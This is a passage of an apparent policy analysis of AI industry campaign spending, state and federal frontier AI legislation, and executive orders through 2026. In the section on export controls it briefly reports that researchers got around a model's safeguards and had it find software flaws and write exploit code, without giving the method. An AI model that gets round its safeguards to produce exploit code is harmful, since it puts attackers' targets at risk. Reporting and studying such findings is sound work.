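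Smaller groups take other positions. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit led by former Trump adviser Taylor Budowich, promotes the administration's approach to AI. Guardrails Alliance, backed by technology workers, wants safety rules and stronger workers' rights, but had less than $400,000 in the bank in July.

Published totals for this spending vary widely because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, a total that combines the two opposing sides. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by 17 groups as of June. AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs'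 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The $250 million figure in headlines includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about twice as much as AI donors.

### The New York primary

The two networks first opposed each other directly in the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former employee of the data company Palantir, had cosponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future made him its main target. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that by February Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him.

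By the end, Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million against Bores, more than a fifth of its spending on all races. Public First's Democratic super PAC had spent $13.2 million for him. Other tallies of support for Bores are higher because they include more groups. City & State (2026) cites about $18 million, including spending by a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

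Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million on the primary, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of the group's first victories in a competitive race. But Lasher had also cosponsored the RAISE Act, the law that had made Bores a target, and he wanted a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

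The race is also weak evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher was the favorite, endorsed by the retiring congressman, the governor and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million on him. Together with the $8.2 million, that makes about $18 million, roughly what Bores' supporters spent, so neither man had a clear advantage in outside money. The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began. But Calvin had reason to portray them as a failure, and a little-known candidate might have risen in the polls anyway.

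Donors may have been more interested in other politicians than in Bores. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, argues that Leading the Future was warning legislators that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and that Public First was promising to defend those legislators (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Newsday (2026) reported that Bores also warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers.

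If the attacks deterred legislators from introducing AI bills, election results would not show it. A researcher could test this by comparing the AI bills that legislators in safe and competitive seats introduced before and after the attacks began. At least one legislator was not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized super PAC money in his campaign and won a state Senate seat the same day.

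### The November results

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on November 3 and that groups favoring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into wins. Leading the Future spent about $5 million, its largest amount in the general election, on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

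Some widely quoted figures on these losses are weak evidence about AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) later showed that cryptocurrency groups supplied most of the money, including $58.6 million for three Republicans who lost.

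The party swing also makes the AI results hard to interpret. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those the safety side supported, but any group that had backed Republicans in those races would have done badly. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but those measures concerned local building projects, not the testing of frontier models.

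Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. According to White, Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network it modeled itself on, used the same strategy. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing a sure winner does not change who sits in Congress, but it may make the winner more willing to meet with donors.

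### Whether spending buys closure

Campaign money could close a subsystem if it removed critics from Congress, frightened others into silence or secured a federal law that barred states from regulating the subject. Little of this had happened by December 2026. Lasher will take a seat that Leading the Future fought to keep from a supporter of the RAISE Act, members of Congress continue to introduce AI bills, and no federal law overrides state rules on frontier models. But it is early to judge, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

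The best evidence for the power of lobbying is the government's reversal of its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia increased its lobbying sevenfold in 2025, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* suggests that the reversal was one of the government's rewards to big spenders. The timing is consistent with this, but Nvidia's chief executive could also talk to the president directly, and officials had their own reasons for the change. Even if the lobbying worked, winning one decision is ordinary influence and does not show that others were excluded.

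The opposite argument is that companies with a secure monopoly over AI governance would not need to spend so publicly. Leading the Future began a month after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation. Kovacevich thinks it was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws. Whether the vote or Anthropic prompted it, the donors were reacting to a threat they could not stop by other means. Culpepper argued that business tends to do best on issues voters ignore, so attack ads that draw attention to AI regulation are an odd choice for an industry that already controls it.

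But heavy spending does not prove weakness. Campaign Legal Center notes that oil and drug companies have spent heavily for decades, often to protect what they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic are also each worth close to $1 trillion, so $180 million is less than 0.01% of their combined value. Companies might spend that much as a precaution even if they felt quite safe.

The public spending is mainly evidence about Congress and the states, where donors evidently expect opponents who can beat them. It is much weaker evidence about the executive branch, where a company can have privileged access even if it has to fight for votes elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, while the super PACs were fighting over House seats, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were commenting privately on the White House's framework for reviewing their models.

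### Why labs are on opposite sides

Public First's $80 million contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Insiders in a policy monopoly may disagree with each other, but they do not usually pay to elect people who would regulate them more strictly.

Some observers see an honest disagreement about regulation. Others see a contest over which companies will influence future law, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. Critics have also suggested that the rules Anthropic supports would help its business. The spending is consistent with all of these accounts, because a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it.

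Whatever the motives, the split weakens the labs as a group. Legislators who hear opposite advice from OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive have no industry consensus to defer to. The split also gives politicians who want regulation a source of money. Public First spent far more to support Bores than Leading the Future spent to oppose him.

The dispute goes further than the nuclear insiders' quarrels over who should build reactors, because it concerns whether states can make binding rules at all. But most of the people known to be funding it build frontier models or invest in them. A candidate who wants millions of dollars for taking a position on AI can turn to two main networks. A lab or its president is a leading donor to each, and neither network campaigns to stop frontier development. Groups that want a halt, or that care most about jobs, have far less to spend.

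## Legislation fought in public, in the states and in Congress

AI companies and their investors spend heavily on elections because legislatures can still pass rules they dislike. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, all bills on frontier models, tested the limits of that power. Each was debated publicly for months, then reached a stage where a governor or a few negotiators could change the outcome in private. Legislatures publish drafts and record votes, so outsiders can compare a bill before and after that stage.

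### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, and three sponsored this one: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, now called Encode AI.

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June 2024 staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood then. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably grave harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance from 2028,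 and a new state board would have overseen the system. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with objections, and that OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI instead. In all, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition, according to *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* in the San Francisco Public Press.

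Anthropic changed the bill by asking for amendments, partly in letters that anyone could read, though many of its proposals failed. In June the Assembly committee had strengthened the bill, partly by adding the audits, but another committee softened it in August. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but was not certain.

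The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1, so opposition there grew even after the August amendments.

Wiener's bill passed all three floor votes, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. The first objection is a reason for a broader law, and the second is a reason for a lighter one. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he said the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

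The veto gave most of the labs what they wanted, but it is limited evidence that they controlled the governor, because an official who worries about his state's economy may protect its largest industry without being asked. The veto message does not mention lobbying, so it cannot show how much the lobbying mattered.

### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend rules for frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. It reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a second bill on its work, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored the new bill, and the Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

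SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and no state agency approves models before release. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, and the law protects some employees who report dangers.

Anthropic supported the bill, as did labor unions, AI safety groups and other civil society organizations. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. Google took no public position, and Meta started a super PAC to resist regulation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while TechNet and the state chamber of commerce opposed it unless Wiener changed it.

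Wiener did change SB 53. The bill was at its strongest in July, when it went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in secret which bills may proceed. It came out weaker on August 29 and had been amended again by September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the cuts and says their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The table combines that list with the San Francisco Public Press' account.

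| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks |
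| Risk assessments of models used inside a company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last of these changes made the bill stricter.

Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said the changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener negotiated with TechNet. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* quotes a Politico report of "months of intense discussions" with an industry group that included Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Wiener's staff told the San Francisco Public Press they could not say who had made particular edits, and nobody in the Capitol took credit.

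The removal of audits comes closer to meeting Carpenter's standard for capture than most of the evidence about frontier AI. That standard requires a statement of the public interest, which the governor's own experts had supplied by recommending outside assessments. A legislative committee then recorded that the audits were removed to satisfy opponents. The record does not show which companies asked for this or why. There was also a respectable argument for waiting, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described AI auditing as a "nascent industry" in an earlier analysis.

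The Assembly passed the final text of SB 53 on September 12, by 59 votes to 7 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, or 57 to 7 according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Senate agreed the next day, 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, so Newsom's complaint about regulating models by their size cannot fully explain the veto. The bills differed more in what they required companies to do.

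The companies covered by SB 53 were already doing much of what it requires. Anthropic said in its endorsement that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs followed. KQED was more critical, titling its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But a company can abandon a voluntary practice at any time, whereas it now risks a fine if it breaks its published framework. Of the five companies that meet the law's thresholds by the San Francisco Public Press' count (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), only Anthropic publicly supported it.

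### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53. The New York bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted companies to report incidents that raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been harmed yet. The bill would have let state officials read most of the passages that companies blacked out of their published safety plans. It set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

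After failing to stop the bill in the legislature, NetChoice, the American Innovators Network and other trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry campaign group put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Leading the Future attacked Bores and donated to Hochul's reelection campaign.

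In December Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with language from SB 53, according to two people who had seen the changes (Lapowsky, *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). The reason she gave in her approval message was that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The sponsors had set out to write a stronger law than California's, and City & State (2025) described a standoff.

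They settled before the end of the month. The agreed text is based on California's law, but the legislators won back several provisions, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York's Department of Financial Services gets a new office to oversee large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The top fine was cut by 90 percent, the same proportion as in California.

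### What the public fights and the private talks decided

Without the public fights over California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the largest labs would probably face no binding safety rules in either state, since most of the industry's trade groups wanted the bills to fail. Private talks determined how strong the laws would be, and moved both texts a long way toward what labs could accept.

These talks were less exclusive than the White House's discussions of its framework in 2026. Advocacy groups and academics took part in California, and in New York the sponsors bargained directly with the governor. The earlier drafts were public, so critics can list what was cut from them. This fits an issue network better than a monopoly, although the companies were evidently the network's strongest members.

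A late compromise in one state can shape law elsewhere. California legislators softened their bill after talks with the industry, and the resulting text became the starting point in New York. OpenAI has said it hopes similar state laws will become the federal standard. If that happens, California's compromise could set the terms for the whole country. Insiders can therefore use venue shopping, usually a tactic of people who have lost elsewhere, by settling early in a favorable place and then promoting the result.

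However, two Democratic states are a small sample, and governors often soften regulatory bills on subjects where no closed group exists. A better test would compare these laws with other technology laws the same governors signed, to see whether the frontier labs won unusually large concessions.

### How many state laws concern frontier AI

State legislatures consider many AI bills, most of which have little to do with the labs' most capable models. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) counted 1,136 bills in 2025, of which 136 became law. Of those laws, 26 regulate AI companies. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, put the number of new laws at roughly 100, in 38 states. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be no more than about 2 percent of either total of new laws.

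The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) used a narrower definition and tracked 210 bills relevant to private companies. About 9 percent passed. Only six of the 210 bills, or 2.9 percent, concerned frontier or foundation models, meaning large models that companies can adapt to many uses.

No full count for 2026 seems to be available yet, but Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call the year's sessions the busiest so far in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. By early June, Illinois legislators had passed a frontier safety bill of their own, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that public anxiety and the coming elections had made legislators bolder and weakened the industry's campaign against state rules.

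The best statistical study of what leads states to pass AI laws, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), covers an earlier period, from 2018 to 2022. It examined 181 bills, of which 27 became law, and estimated each state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year from its economy, education levels, party control and other conditions. States were less likely to adopt a law when unemployment or inflation was high. Large states and states under full Democratic control appeared more likely to adopt one, but the evidence for this was weaker.

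They also analyzed more than 1,700 individual votes on the final passage of 32 bills. They estimated that Democrats had a 99.8 percent chance of voting yes on consumer protection bills, such as those limiting discriminatory algorithms, and Republicans an 84 percent chance. They found no clear party difference on other AI bills, which mostly promoted economic development.

These results look like ordinary party politics, but they cannot rule out company influence, because the study did not measure lobbying or campaign donations. Most bills also die before a final vote, often in committees where an industry's objections may go unrecorded. The finding on inflation may reflect something else that changed in the same years, because the study used the national rate, which has only one value per year.

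Parinandi and colleagues found no sign that states followed their neighbors or states with similar politics, but the bills they studied came before ChatGPT and dealt with matters such as facial recognition and hiring software. New York's near-copy of California's SB 53 suggests that states may follow one another on frontier AI, perhaps because few legislatures have the expertise to draft such a law themselves.

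### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike state laws can fight each one or ask Congress to preempt them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from the budget bill. The ban would have stopped both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A group with firm control of Congress should not lose by that much. But the margin probably exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because senators who liked the ban had little reason to vote to keep it once it was certain to fail.

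The idea soon returned. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and on June 4, 2026, three House members from each party released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group. The 269-page draft combined federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

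The draft combined the two to give each side something it wanted, but industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought the harm from its preemption of state laws outweighed the good in the rest.

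On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It required risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, and placed heavier duties on larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

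In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the model's outside evaluators would not need licenses. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

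Interest groups often write bills for legislators, so the draft is evidence of ordinary influence. But it also shows that Anthropic worked in private on terms that differed from what many of its public allies wanted. The company had supported SB 53 and helped fund a group that defends supporters of state regulation. Because of the leak, Anthropic benefited less from working in private, since it had to answer its critics before any member of Congress had introduced the text.

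### The main federal proposals in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three detailed plans to regulate frontier models. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
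| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over releases | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
| Status on December 4 | Not law | Not law | Discussion draft |

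The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center require limits on how quickly models' capabilities grow, which could stop companies from fully automating AI research. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from June, when even the leading bipartisan proposal included preemption. The change has lost or at least delayed some Republican support. Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined Trahan's revision, although the two are still talking.

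In September Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with traits that might lead to it, and would pause advanced AI development. Major labs are unlikely to support a bill that would end their main project, but Sanders could still introduce it, and senators discussed it alongside a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a plan by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to require a kill switch. None of these had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

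All three detailed plans would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, alongside the testing center. It could eventually become the single powerful venue that frontier AI lacks, and the labs would have strong reason to build close ties with it. People who lost there could still turn to state legislatures, because the plans leave stronger state laws in place. The new regulator would also answer to a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss, so the plans might strengthen the White House more than the labs. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

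### Two explanations for the lack of a federal law

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December.

A policy monopoly could produce this result. Companies content with the existing rules only have to stop new bills, and Congress offers many ways to do so, from holding a bill in committee to having party leaders keep it off the schedule. A bill that never comes to a vote leaves no record of who stopped it.

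Deadlock could produce the same result without any help from the labs. Most bills on most subjects fail, and AI regulation divides the parties, the labs and the safety groups. The June draft had opponents on every side. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Trump's opposition alone might discourage Republican leaders from scheduling a vote.

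The fight over preemption helps distinguish monopoly from deadlock. Much of the industry wanted Congress to override state laws, but that effort failed in 2025 and had not succeeded by December 2026. A monopoly should be able to pass the bills it wants as well as stop those it opposes. Under deadlock neither kind passes, and neither has so far. The evidence therefore favors deadlock, though it also fits a weaker version of the monopoly theory, in which labs and their allies can stop federal bills but cannot pass them.

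Even that weaker power would leave other parts of government free to act. In Delmas and Heiman's account of nuclear power, a divided Congress gave the courts more room to make policy stricter. With frontier AI, Congress's inaction has left room for California and New York to pass laws, and for the White House to write a framework that it will not publish.

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide a better test because Democrats will control it. The monopoly explanation will look much stronger if the labs unite against a bill with majority support and party leaders then refuse to hold a vote on it. If both chambers pass a bill and Trump vetoes it, the president will have been the obstacle.

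## Executive orders and their reversal

Because Congress has passed no law on frontier models, presidents have made most federal policy on them by executive order. An executive order directs how agencies use powers that existing law gives them. A president can sign one without a vote, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Federal policy on frontier AI has changed direction repeatedly since 2023.

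### From reporting to deregulation, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order directed the commerce secretary to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models with possible military as well as civilian uses (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe any such model they were training or planned to train, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defense.

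Until officials chose other criteria, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The government would therefore have known about the largest models and where companies could train them quickly, but a lab did not need permission to release a model.

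President Trump revoked President Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new goal. It also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

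The White House published the AI Action Plan that July. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to the government's page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. By then the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which put export controls on model weights. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

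On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order (Federal Register, 2025) required the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order also required the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state laws with federal rules.

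The order criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. But it also required the commerce secretary to identify laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and opponents could try to argue that California's SB 53, which relies on disclosure, is one of them. The order could not repeal any state law by itself, since each step depended on a court, an agency or Congress. New York settled the terms of its RAISE Act later the same month. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a unified federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

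### The turn toward security review

The administration's tone changed in the spring of 2026. NOTUS attributed the change to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that it alarmed intelligence officials. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, set up voluntary reviews, which officials later described in an unpublished framework.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21, with technology executives present, but canceled because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. Defense One (2026) attributed the cancellation to industry complaints. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 "the AI industry's latest victory".

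It is unclear how much the companies won. The Next Web described the 90 days as mandatory, but an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, described the earlier version as voluntary too. If the earlier version was voluntary, the companies won a shorter review but were not freed from a legal duty. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) concluded that the core of the draft, including classified review of frontier models, had survived.

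Defense One also reported that the June order forbids agencies from requiring licenses. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower. It only avoids creating a licensing power and leaves powers under other laws untouched. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days later.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

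Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. The company received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

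Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it required a license before any foreign person could access either model, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The legal basis was new. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. It treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to let the department control such use, which suggests they thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued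 to overturn the directive.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

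On June 26 Lutnick allowed a group of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models after 18 days. Fable came back worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could restore the controls if Anthropic broke those promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

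### The limits on GPT-5.6

The controls on Anthropic were still in force when OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to release the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

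On June 26 about 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected limits this severe. The company described its cooperation as voluntary. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* also said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default."

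The limits ended on July 9, when OpenAI released the model broadly. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made the model safer.

### What changed and what stayed the same

| | Biden, from October 2023 | Trump, 2025 | Trump, 2026 | Changed? |
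|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | "Global AI dominance" | Innovation and security | Yes |
| Information from labs | Mandatory reports on the largest models | Reporting duty revoked | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Yes |
| Restrictions on particular American models | None | None | Two Anthropic models for 18 days, GPT-5.6 for 13 | Yes |
| State AI laws | No order against them | Order to challenge them and withhold money | Recommendations to Congress for a unified federal approach | Yes |
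| Testing by the Commerce Department's center | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |
| General license to release a model | None | None | None | No |
| Federal law on frontier models | None | None | None | No |

### Why the reversals count against a monopoly

In less than three years, American policy went from mandatory reporting to deregulation and then to restrictions on individual products, sharp turns that a policy monopoly should prevent.

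A reversal is evidence against a monopoly only if the insiders would have wanted to stop it. NOTUS reported that technology groups had threatened to challenge the reporting requirement in Biden's order, so they may have welcomed Trump's revocation of it. The end of the diffusion rule also removed a burden on the industry. A monopoly could persist through such changes, and its insiders could even bring them about.

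The restrictions of June 2026 are much stronger evidence because they hurt two leading labs as they launched their best products. Neither lab could keep its launch on schedule, even though both had excellent access to policymakers. Anthropic said it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach in the June 2 order, and Altman had met White House officials early that month.

A fair explanation of why officials acted is that the technology changed, rather than the balance of power. Any government might restrict a model that it thought could help attackers break into banks or power grids. But a monopoly is supposed to control how people understand new facts as well as who responds to them. In 2025 the administration treated frontier AI mainly as a race to win. By the end of June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe was comparing the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, Sobhan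 reported.

The new image also gave new officials a role. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for review, after consulting others. These officials were new to the process but were already government insiders, and no union, court or citizens' group forced the change. The restrictions are therefore evidence against control by the labs, but they do not show that the field is open.

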